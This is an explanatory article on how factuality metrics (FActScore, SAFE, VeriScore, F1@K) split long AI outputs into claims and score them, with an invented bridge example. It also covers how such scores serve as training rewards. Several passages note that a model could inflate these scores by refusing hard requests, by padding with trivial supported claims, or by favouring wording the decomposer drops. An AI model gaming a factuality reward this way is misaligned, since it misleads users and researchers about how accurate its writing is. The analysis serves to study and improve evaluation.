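# Splitting Long Outputs into Checkable Claims for Factuality and Citation Rewards

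## How a report becomes a list of claims and then a score

Language models write long factual texts, such as biographies, answers to open questions, and the cited reports that "deep research" agents produce after searching the web. Checking these texts by hand is slow and expensive. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per text to check model-written biographies that averaged only 110 to 155 words. Most checking is therefore automatic, and most automatic methods share one design. A program splits the text into short statements, called claims, compares each claim with evidence, and turns the verdicts into a score. Researchers built these methods to compare finished models. Some researchers now also use the score as a reward in training, so the way the program splits a text affects what the model learns to write.

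### Why one verdict is rarely enough

A long text usually mixes true and false statements. Min and colleagues found between 26 and 41 pieces of information in the average biography, depending on which of three commercial models wrote it. A typical ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information it did not.

An all-or-nothing score discards most of this information. Suppose each claim in a text has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A text with 40 claims is then entirely right only about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). A writer whose claims are right 80% of the time almost never produces an error-free text of that length, so both writers usually score zero. Errors cluster in real texts, which makes the exact figure only illustrative, but the problem remains. Min and colleagues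 give the example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. A rule that requires full support gives both of them zero.

Whole-text verdicts can still work as a training signal. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 0 if a checking model found a contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. Training on this reward cut the rate of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, more than training on the share of supported claims did. The rule requires only that the documents not contradict the answer, which is easier to satisfy than requiring them to support everything in it. The researchers still split answers into claims to measure whether the training had worked.

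Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, use the stricter test, in which an answer with even one unsupported sentence gets no reward. They started from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and about 21% of its answers passed. After training, 41% passed, but the average answer shrank from 16.0 factual sentences to 11.7.

A single verdict also doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) name two practical benefits of splitting: a search engine can look for evidence on one point, and a failed check identifies the part of the text that failed.

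### The steps from text to score

The idea of small content units comes from summary evaluation. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed comparing summaries by the "summarization content units" they express. They gave more weight to units that appeared in more of the human-written summaries, because they wanted to measure whether a summary had picked the important content. Min and colleagues adopted a unit of similar size to check truth against a source, and weighted every unit equally.

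The first step today is decomposition. A decomposer, usually a language model prompted with a few examples, reads the report and writes a list of claims, short statements that someone can check individually. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), people split 500 Chinese answers to open questions into 4,956 claims, about ten per answer.

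Many claims make no sense outside their original paragraph. "He was 25 years old" is useless as a search query without the person's name and the occasion. So the decomposer, or a second model, restores the missing context.

The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition* (2026), a paper on training decomposers, shows how a current system filters out statements that no evidence could settle. It keeps concrete assertions about events, states and relations, and leaves out opinions, instructions, headings and speculation not attributed to anyone in particular. It also keeps reports of what someone said, even if what they said is speculative. How much such a filter removes depends on the text. Of the 2,907 sentences in the Chinese answers, Zhang and colleagues' annotators classed 2,484 as fact, 258 as opinion and 64 as instruction. They sorted the sentences before splitting them, whereas other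 systems split and filter in a single prompt.

For each remaining claim, the system collects evidence from an encyclopedia, a web search or the pages that the report cites. A verifier, normally another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it "supported" if the evidence backs it and "unsupported" if not. Readers can easily mistake "unsupported" for "false". In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked annotators to judge 320 claims against web search results. The annotators found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted and the other 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, as many systems do. For most claims in that class, the search had found either no relevant evidence or evidence that covered only part of the claim, and some of those claims may well be true.

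The last step is addition. Let T be the number of claims on the list and S the number that the verifier found supported. The usual score is factual precision:

factual precision = S / T

Three widely used methods, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, all follow this sequence in some form, and it is still standard. The four factuality checkers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) differ in the size of their claims, where they look for evidence and how they verify, but they all split a text into claims before checking them.

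Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. The assumptions are harder to defend for a report on a disputed policy. Factual precision also ignores omissions, so a report with only one safe, correct claim scores 1/1. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists other qualities that affect how good a research report is, including coverage of the evidence, handling of contradictions and coherence, and argues that one fixed score can rarely capture them all.

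### Factuality and attribution

A verifier can check the same claim for factuality, meaning whether any trusted evidence supports it, and for attribution, meaning whether the source cited in the text supports it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a statement s as attributable to a source passage P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The definition deliberately does not require s to be true, since P may be wrong, and the paper leaves the quality of the source to a separate check.

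A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false, as when a report repeats an error from a poor web page. A report may also state something true but cite a page that never mentions it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, therefore requires two verdicts for every claim. Checkers may base the citation verdict only on the sources the report originally cited, but they may base the fact verdict on everything they have gathered.

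The presence of a citation is weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In a 2023 sample from Perplexity's search-based system, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones. Newer research agents cite far more heavily, and the open question is now which claims to include in the denominator of the score. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) count the claims that are supported by the pages cited for them, and report that count as a share of the claims with a citation and as a share of all claims. On one set of questions, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 63.6% by the first measure and 28.8% by the second, for the same reports. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. LangChain's open agent scored slightly higher than Perplexity's on cited claims (72.5% against 71.7%) but far lower on all claims (39.7%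 against 56.4%).

### One text, four scores

Splitting has effects of the same size, and a small invented example is enough to show them. Suppose a model's report on a fictional bridge reads:

> The Arvik bridge opened in 2014 and cost €90 million. It carries 12,000 vehicles a day, more than any other crossing in the county. The money was not well spent.

The only source, also invented, is the one the report cites, so checking factuality and checking attribution give the same result here. According to this source, the bridge opened in 2014, cost €80 million and carried 12,000 vehicles a day in 2019. The source contains no comparison with other crossings and no judgment about the spending.

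A decomposer that treats each sentence as one claim produces three claims, and all of them fail. The first sentence has the wrong cost, the second makes a comparison the source lacks, and the third is an opinion. A decomposer that aims for atomic claims, meaning claims with a single piece of information each, produces five:

- The Arvik bridge opened in 2014. (supported)
- The Arvik bridge cost €90 million. (contradicted)
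- The Arvik bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day. (supported)
- The Arvik bridge carries more vehicles a day than any other crossing in the county. (no evidence)
- The money spent on the Arvik bridge was not well spent. (opinion)

The score is 2/5 if the opinion stays on the list and counts as unsupported, and 2/4 if the system drops it as uncheckable. If the decomposer also emits two claims that the source supports, "The Arvik bridge exists" and "The Arvik bridge carries vehicles", the 2/4 rises to 4/6.

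| How the system splits the text | S | T | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Atomic claims, opinion counted as unsupported | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Atomic claims, opinion dropped | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Atomic claims, opinion dropped, two trivial claims added | 4 | 6 | 67% |

The report and the source are the same in every row. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's decomposer on real text, it produced claims of the kind in the last row, including "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number". Adding any supported claim to the list raises the score if it is below 100%.

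The scores in the example also depend on the verifier's judgment. The traffic figure dates from 2019, but the report uses the present tense. A strict verifier would reject the claim, changing the four scores to 0/3, 1/5, 1/4 and 3/6. Adding the two trivial claims would then double the score, from 25% to 50%.

None of these numbers is clearly the right one. Scoring by sentence hides that two of the report's figures match the source, and the 67% is partly credit for mentioning a bridge at all. A careful reader would also notice that the complaint about wasted money relies on the cost, the one figure the report gets wrong. None of the four scores reflects this, because S/T gives that error no more weight than any other.

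### From score to training signal

A generous decomposer is tolerable for comparing finished models, as long as it is equally generous to all of them, but it is more of a problem in training. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring system gives each answer a reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares each reward with the average of its group. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which builds its reward partly from claim counts, subtracts the group average from each answer's reward and calls the difference the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers in a group score the same, for instance because they all fail an all-or-nothing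 test, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. GRPO also does not check whether answers are true, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, but uses whatever rewards the checker supplies.

Small scoring differences can therefore affect what the policy learns to write. Suppose it writes eight equally accurate reports on the Arvik bridge, each wording the complaint about the money differently. The decomposer keeps the complaint as a claim in seven reports, which score 2/5, and drops it from the eighth, which scores 2/4. The group average is 0.4125, so the eighth report gets an advantage of +0.0875 and the others get −0.0125 each, although no report is better than another.

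The standard form of GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages about +2.47 and −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the advantages take these values whenever one answer in a group of eight beats seven equal ones, whether it leads by a small margin or is a perfect report among seven worthless ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed this division and got better and more varied answers where rewards were noisy and close together, though its rewards came from a learned reward model, not from claim counts.

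Without the division, the push is smaller but has the same direction. Pushes from different prompts will mostly cancel if the decomposer drops opinions at random. But they add up if it reliably drops opinions with a certain wording or draws extra easy claims from a certain kind of sentence, and training then rewards the policy for writing that way.

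## How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore extract claims

How a decomposer treats opinions and easy sentences depends on its instructions and on how much of the text it reads. Most later work follows the pattern set by FActScore in 2023 and by SAFE and VeriScore in 2024. These designs differ in what the decomposer reads, what it discards and where the verifier looks for evidence. SAFE and VeriScore each responded to faults in an earlier design.

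### FActScore: one sentence at a time

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies that a model writes on request. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread over 20 combinations of region and fame. A program splits each biography into sentences and gives them one at a time to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and eight worked examples. According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), seven of the examples are fixed and one is retrieved for each sentence.

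The instruction doesn't define "fact", so the examples determine the size of the claims, and they split sentences into small ones. One example turns a sentence about a music producer into ten claims, including "Willie Nelson is an artist". Another has eight claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, five of which repeat one another with a few words added each time, from "Collins became an astronaut" to the full statement that NASA selected him in its third group in 1963. If the full statement is true, so are the other four, and together they add five to both S and T.

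The decomposer processes each sentence without its neighbors, so many claims begin with "he" or "she". This does little harm in FActScore, because the program checks every claim against the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. It retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens (word pieces) from that page and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. A stricter variant adds a second model, which estimates how likely each word of the claim is, and accepts a claim only if both methods accept it.

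FActScore's automatic version discards no extracted facts. Human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that were unrelated to the person or that elaborated on an earlier false fact. These facts stayed in the denominator, so they counted as failures. This mattered most for Perplexity's search-based system, which often copied search results that had little to do with the request. Its human-labeled score was 71.5%, but would be about 85% without the irrelevant facts, based on the published label counts.

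A model's FActScore is the average of S/T over the biographies it wrote. Refusals don't count, and ChatGPT refused about 14% of the requests. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing difficult cases, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts with the score.

The formula in the FActScore paper has no length penalty, but the software released with it applies one by default. If a text has fewer than ten facts, the software multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/T), where T is the number of facts. For a text with five facts, this factor is 0.37. FActScores reported in two papers may therefore differ in whether they include a penalty for short answers.

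### SAFE: revision, relevance and web search

FActScore's claims can't be checked against the whole web when they don't identify their subject, as in Song and colleagues' example "His notable film credits include The Game". Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) to check long answers on 38 topics against Google results.

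SAFE begins much as FActScore does. Song and colleagues found that its extraction prompt is FActScore's with a short task description in front. SAFE then makes two more model calls per claim. The first uses the full response to replace vague references in the claim with names. The second checks whether the claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE drops the claim if it is not. Wei and colleagues give the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

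A language model then writes search queries for each remaining claim, reads the results and reasons about whether they support it. The original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5 for this, according to the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025). *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE runs five searches per claim and that many return the same results. Each claim is labeled supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Precision is calculated from only the supported and unsupported claims, so an off-topic claim doesn't lower the SAFE score, whereas FActScore's annotators counted it as a failure.

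Song and colleagues object most strongly to SAFE's relevance check. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims (roughly 13 of 23) to be relevant, and the rest to be tautologies or not claims at all. This sample is too small to establish an error rate. Their main example is also debatable. Someone had asked what the insides of the most beautiful castles looked like, and SAFE removed the claim that Castello Maniace in Siracusa was built from 1232 to 1239. Construction dates arguably aren't relevant to that question, though the castle is.

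The share of claims that SAFE removes also varies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFE on the answers that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave to 190 prompts. The average answer contained 46.0 claims. SAFE labeled 30.5 of them supported and 14.7 unsupported, which leaves 0.8, or about 2%, with neither label.

The other complaints are easier to verify. Revising and filtering claims one at a time is slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims with GPT-4 without parallel calls. The relevance check also doesn't test whether evidence could settle a claim, so a relevant opinion passes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used SAFE to check answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added a separate filter before it to remove opinions.

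### VeriScore: one step with a sliding window

VeriScore replaces SAFE's extraction, revision and relevance calls with a single extraction call. The extractor still splits one sentence at a time, but its input is a sliding window that also includes up to three sentences before that sentence and one after it. Markers show which sentence to split. If the text answers a question, the question goes at the front of the window. If there is no question and the paragraph has more than five sentences, the paragraph's first sentence goes there instead.

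The model takes names, dates and places from this context but should extract claims only from the marked sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), which proposes a more structured kind of claim, also notes that SAFE restores context in a separate step after splitting, while VeriScore does both at once. VeriScore's approach takes less computation, but a name that last appeared five sentences earlier may be outside the window.

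VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as claims that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as a time, a place or a relative clause. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." describes one event, so it is one claim. The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions. It keeps quotations word for word, with their source where possible. Every claim must use names instead of pronouns and may contain at most one embedded clause. For a sentence with nothing to check, the model should output "No verifiable claim."

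The prompt doesn't fit the definition perfectly. It also includes an instruction to extract as many fine-grained facts as possible, and one of its examples splits a sentence about sweet potato roots into five claims: the roots are large, they are starchy, they taste sweet, they are tuberous, and they are used as a vegetable. Song and colleagues describe their definition as a working one. They found it hard to decide, for instance, whether a victory that "solidified" a fighter's reputation is one state or an event and two states.

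The finished claim serves as the search query. The verifier receives the title, link and snippet of up to ten Google results, but not the full pages. It should accept a claim only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. To see whether full pages would help, Song and colleagues read the pages behind the snippets for 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive, which settled one claim. Two others were too vague to check. Further searching on the remaining 12 produced only a weak contradiction of one, so evidence on most of this small sample was hard to find anywhere.

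The choice of evidence can matter more than how the text is split into claims. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims that VeriScore had extracted from biographies, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search. For models that write long answers, precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the models changed. A FActScore and a VeriScore for the same biography can therefore differ widely even if both decomposers extract the same claims.

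VeriScore has no relevance check, so a true claim about the wrong subject earns full credit. Amatya and colleagues added a filter for such claims, which lowered the precision of models that write long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of questions. When two of the researchers audited the filter, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Song and colleagues had found a similar weakness in SAFE's relevance check. This evidence counts against trusting such a filter blindly, but ignoring relevance also measurably inflates precision.

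### F1@K and the choice of K

Because factual precision ignores omissions, Wei and colleagues added a recall term to SAFE, and VeriScore adopted it. Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer should contain, so a chosen number K stands in for one. A text reaches full recall once it contains K supported claims. With P for factual precision, the formulas are:

recall R = min(1, S / K)

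F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

As long as S is no larger than K, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Under precision alone, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current precision. Under F1@K, the short form shows that the chance only has to be higher than S/(T + K), half the current score. Suppose K is 20 and an answer has 20 claims, 8 of them supported. Precision and F1@K are both 0.40. If the writer adds ten weaker claims and three are supported, precision falls to 11/30, or 0.37, but F1@K rises to 22/50, or 0.44. Once the text has K supported claims, recall stays at 1, and more claims affect the score only through precision.

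Scores therefore depend heavily on K. Wei and colleagues based recall on the answer length that people prefer, and reported results for K = 64 and K = 178. *HalluLens* gives their scores for GPT-4 Turbo as 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178, for the same answers. *FactAlign* (2024), an early training paper that followed SAFE, used K = 100.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of text to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the models in the comparison. K was 32 for LongFact (the question set released with SAFE), 26 for biographies, 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 4 for short factual questions. A two-sentence answer therefore isn't expected to contain as many claims as an essay, but the metric still favors wordier models. On the short questions, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per answer and GPT-4o averaged 3.39. GPT-4o had a higher share of supported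 claims, 74.7% against 72.7%, but a lower VeriScore. Song and colleagues question whether longer answers should always score higher.

Setting K to a median over the tested models also makes each model's score depend on the other models. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. They fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general questions, using medians from an earlier group. Adding one more trained model to that group would have raised K to 23 and 21. This would have lowered every score by 0.01 to 0.02, enough to erase the statistical significance of the one real improvement in their comparison.

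Researchers disagree on what the median should count. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a training paper, describes K as the median number of supported claims. If an answer typical of its group has 20 claims, 10 of them supported, it scores 0.50 under the first definition (K = 20) and 0.67 under the second (K = 10).

Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reject this kind of recall. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant", because the median length of some models' answers is a poor guide to how much a complete answer should contain. They also object that recall can rise above 1. That is true of S/K on its own, but the formula Song and colleagues published caps recall at 1, so only the first objection applies to it. Chen and colleagues instead report precision and the raw number of supported claims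 separately. This removes K, but it leaves readers to decide how many extra supported claims make up for a loss of precision. Liu and colleagues measure only precision, because choosing K adds subjectivity.

### The Arvik bridge in three pipelines

The table below illustrates how each method's rules apply to the invented report on the Arvik bridge, and does not show real output from the three systems. Every claim is checked against the same invented source, so the methods differ only in extraction and formula. The example assumes that the user asked for a short report on the bridge, that SAFE's relevance check keeps every claim, and that K is 4.

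| Part of the report | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | The Arvik bridge opened in 2014. (supported) | The Arvik bridge opened in 2014. (supported) | The Arvik bridge opened in 2014. (supported) |
| Cost | The Arvik bridge cost €90 million. (unsupported) | The Arvik bridge cost €90 million. (unsupported) | The Arvik bridge cost €90 million. (unsupported) |
| Traffic | It carries 12,000 vehicles a day. (supported) | The Arvik bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day. (supported) | The Arvik bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day. (supported) |
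| Comparison | It carries more vehicles a day than any other crossing in the county. (unsupported) | The Arvik bridge carries more vehicles a day than any other crossing in the county. (unsupported) | The Arvik bridge carries more vehicles a day than any other crossing in the county. (unsupported) |
| Opinion | The money was not well spent. (unsupported) | The money spent on the Arvik bridge was not well spent. (unsupported) | No verifiable claim |
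| Precision | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1@4 | not part of the method | 0.44 | 0.50 |

VeriScore gives the highest score only because it leaves out the opinion. SAFE's revision step replaces "it" with the name of the bridge, which matters for a web search but not for a verifier that already has the right document. Neither SAFE nor VeriScore can identify the county, because its name does not appear in the report.

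Small changes in the settings change these numbers as much as the choice of method does. SAFE's precision would fall to 1/4 if its relevance check wrongly removed the opening year. With K = 10, the F1 scores would be 0.27 for SAFE and 0.29 for VeriScore. The length penalty in the FActScore software would cut the FActScore result from 0.40 to about 0.15, because the text has only five facts.

### How closely the scores match human judgment

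Min and colleagues had people check both FActScore's splitting and its verdicts. Annotators revised the facts that InstructGPT proposed, splitting them in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so InstructGPT had split too finely more often than too coarsely. Other annotators then labeled each fact. Two people labeled each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for Perplexity's.

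FActScore reports that its automatic score comes within 2 percentage points of the human one, but no single version of the method achieved this for all three systems. The version that combined a small open model with the second word-likelihood check was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for Perplexity. The version that used ChatGPT as the verifier was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. In a small trial on ten summaries of research papers instead of biographies, the automatic score was 73.6 and the human one 66.2.

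An average score can also be close to correct when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, as long as the errors in each direction cancel. Min and colleagues measured how well the verifiers found individual unsupported facts using F1. This is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged facts that were unsupported and the share of unsupported facts that were flagged. The ChatGPT version scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies but only 65.8 on Perplexity's. Such errors can matter less in an average over hundreds of texts than in a score for one text.

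In its developers' test on the same biographies, SAFE agreed with human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The developers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. This suggests that the human labels were often wrong, but the developers were judging their own method. SAFE did better in a later outside test. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to Min and colleagues' annotators being limited to Wikipedia. The later paper's rival method reached 89.3% with one search per fact.

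Song and colleagues point out that neither test covers the varied questions SAFE was meant for. For their comparison, they took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit posts, biographies and fiction. Three annotators each chose between SAFE's and VeriScore's claim lists for all 120 texts. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and the preference was slight in 19 of those.

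This study shows that VeriScore is better at leaving out uncheckable material, but not that the resulting score is more accurate. The annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, the one step that might have shortened its lists.

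Song and colleagues tested the verdicts against the 320 human-labeled claims described earlier. Three people judged 50 of those claims, and all three agreed on 82% of the 50. The best automatic verifier, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.84 overall but 0.73 on unsupported claims.

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore in 2026. Two of them labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Both judged that 24 were not claims at all, although VeriScore is supposed to extract only verifiable claims. VeriScore's verdicts matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, more often than the two matched each other (78%). Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision figures are therefore probably too low, and a writer loses credit for many claims that deserve it.

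VeriScore matches human scores better when whole texts are compared. Liu and colleagues ran it with five recent open models on 157 of ChatGPT's old biographies, using Wikipedia as evidence. Its precision correlated with the human FActScores at 0.88 to 0.89, with an average error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is accurate enough to distinguish a good biography from a bad one, but not to rank two whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

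### VeriScore as the usual scorer

VeriScore is still the usual scorer in work on training models for factuality. Chen and colleagues (2026) used it both in their reward and to evaluate the result. *Only Say What You Know* uses it as its primary metric, and Amatya and colleagues used it to score long answers from all five training methods they compared. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore suits more kinds of text than earlier metrics.

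The name VeriScore now covers several different systems. Song and colleagues first used GPT-4 to extract claims and then trained a free replacement based on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its output matched GPT-4's exactly on 43.7% of 300 test inputs, and most of the differences were minor. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to score answers during training, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, and returned to the original trained models for the final evaluation. *Only Say What You Know* uses GPT-5. Even with everything held constant, Amatya and colleagues got identical claim lists from two runs for fewer than half of the responses. VeriScores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers use the same questions.

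The newest objection is to the modifiers that Song and colleagues deliberately added to keep each claim complete. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats it as one claim, so if the year were wrong, the writer would get no credit for the correct population figure.

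## How large a claim should be

The amount of information in each claim determines whether a writer loses credit for the whole France sentence because of one wrong year. Designers of decomposers use very different claim sizes, and the choice changes the score even when the decomposer makes no mistakes.

### From whole sentences to triples

The largest unit in common use is the sentence, which needs no splitting. A VeriScore claim can be nearly as large because it keeps the modifiers of the event it describes. A clause-sized claim has one verb and whatever belongs to it. FActScore's decomposer is meant to produce short sentences with one piece of information each, which most papers call atomic facts. RefChecker (Xiangkun Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces sentences with triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, located in, Europe). TriQua, from August 2026, also uses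 triples but adds qualifiers, such as a date, to those that need them.

Liu and colleagues, who designed TriQua, compare three of these units on the France text, with an added first sentence that places France in Europe. VeriScore turns the two sentences into two claims. RefChecker produces four triples, one each for the location, the population figure, the year of the figure and the exclusion of overseas departments. TriQua produces two facts. One is a plain triple for the location, and the other is a triple for the population with the year and the exclusion attached.

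In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group clauses that belong together into "snippets" instead of splitting them. They argue that a medical judgment often spans several statements. For example, a lab value means little without its reference range, and "A because B" can be wrong even if A and B are both plausible.

### Why "atomic" has no agreed meaning

Most definitions of an atomic claim don't specify how finely to split a text. Min and colleagues ask for "independent facts" and rely on examples to show how small those facts should be. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines a piece of atomic information as an utterance that conveys a single nontrivial fact. Neither wording makes clear whether a date of birth is one fact or three (day, month and year).

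Wanner and colleagues drew on philosophy to decide when to stop splitting a claim. In lectures published in 1918, Bertrand Russell described atomic facts as properties of individual things or relations between them, and all other facts as built from these. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, which grew out of a 1967 paper by Donald Davidson, treats events as individual things too. In this analysis, the sentence "NASA selected Collins in 1963" describes a selection event, and the date is a separate relation between that event and a year. Under the combined rule, each claim states one property of one thing or one relation between two things.

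Wanner and colleagues used this rule to split the 21 example sentences from FActScore's prompt by hand, then used the results as examples in their own prompt, R-ND (for Russellian and neo-Davidsonian). They don't count existence as a property, which rules out claims like "Collins exists", and they don't require claims to be independent of each other. The rule still permits claims with almost no content, and their examples include "He has music" and "She has work".

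The rule is also hard for a model to follow. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims by hand, with separate claims for the month, the day and the year. The R-ND prompt produced eight claims from the same sentence and the other prompts five or six, and none of them divided the date. It isn't obvious that the date should be divided, because logic doesn't determine how much credit a near miss deserves. A writer who gets only the month wrong receives two thirds of the credit for the date if it is split into three claims, but none if it is kept as one.

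### The same biographies under six decomposers

Wanner and colleagues tested how the splitting method affects FActScore. They took the biographies of 500 people that Min and colleagues had collected from each of 12 language models, split every biography with several methods, and computed the score with the same verifier each time.

They also proposed DecompScore, which measures the splitting itself. A verifier judges whether the original sentence, its only evidence, supports each claim. DecompScore is the average number of supported claims per biography, so it rises when a method extracts more claims without inventing any.

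| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a 2023 dataset for checking Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt, a parser-based method | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
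| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

The existing methods produce about 20 to 33 claims per biography, and R-ND produces about ten more than the highest of them. PredPatt has a low FActScore, probably because it produces faulty claims, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The average scores of the other five methods differ by only 2.3 points. WiCE's prompt and R-ND have the same average, although R-ND produces more than twice as many claims.

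The averages don't show that changing the prompt can change which model ranks higher. For the same outputs, the open model Alpaca 65B beats InstructGPT by 46.9% to 43.6% with FActScore's prompt, but InstructGPT is slightly ahead with WiCE's prompt, 43.2% to 42.8%.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest DecompScore, provided that its claims also look complete and atomic on inspection. Inspection is needed because DecompScore counts repeated claims the same as new ones. They illustrate this with a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. FActScore's prompt and R-ND each produce nine claims from it, but several of FActScore's claims only add a detail to an earlier one. If the sentence supports all nine claims on both lists, the lists contribute equally to DecompScore.

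### How the decomposer weights each sentence

The formula for factual precision explains why the number of claims sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. Suppose that sentence i of a report yields nᵢ claims, of which sᵢ are supported. The total number of claims is T = Σnᵢ, and

factual precision = Σsᵢ / Σnᵢ = Σ (nᵢ / T) × (sᵢ / nᵢ)

The last factor, sᵢ/nᵢ, is the sentence's own score. The factor before it, nᵢ/T, is the sentence's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Factual precision is therefore a weighted average of sentence scores, and the decomposer sets the weights by how many claims it draws from each sentence. The formula does not account for a sentence's importance to the reader.

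If a decomposer doubles the number of claims from every sentence and each sentence keeps its own score, the total doesn't move. This may be part of the reason why WiCE's prompt and R-ND agree on average. Uneven splitting is different. Take a report with four true sentences and one false one:

- One claim per sentence gives 4/5, or 80%.
- Five claims from each true sentence and one from the false sentence give 20/21, or 95%.
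- One claim from each true sentence and five false claims from the false sentence give 4/9, or 44%.

Fine splitting of safe sentences thus dilutes an error elsewhere in the report, and fine splitting of a false sentence magnifies its error.

Coarse claims have the opposite problem, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. Suppose a writer gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and puts three details in each sentence. On average, the writer would score 90% if each claim held one detail, but 73% (0.9³) if each claim covered a whole sentence. An equally accurate writer who puts one detail in each sentence would score 90% either way, so coarse claims favor writers who say less in each sentence.

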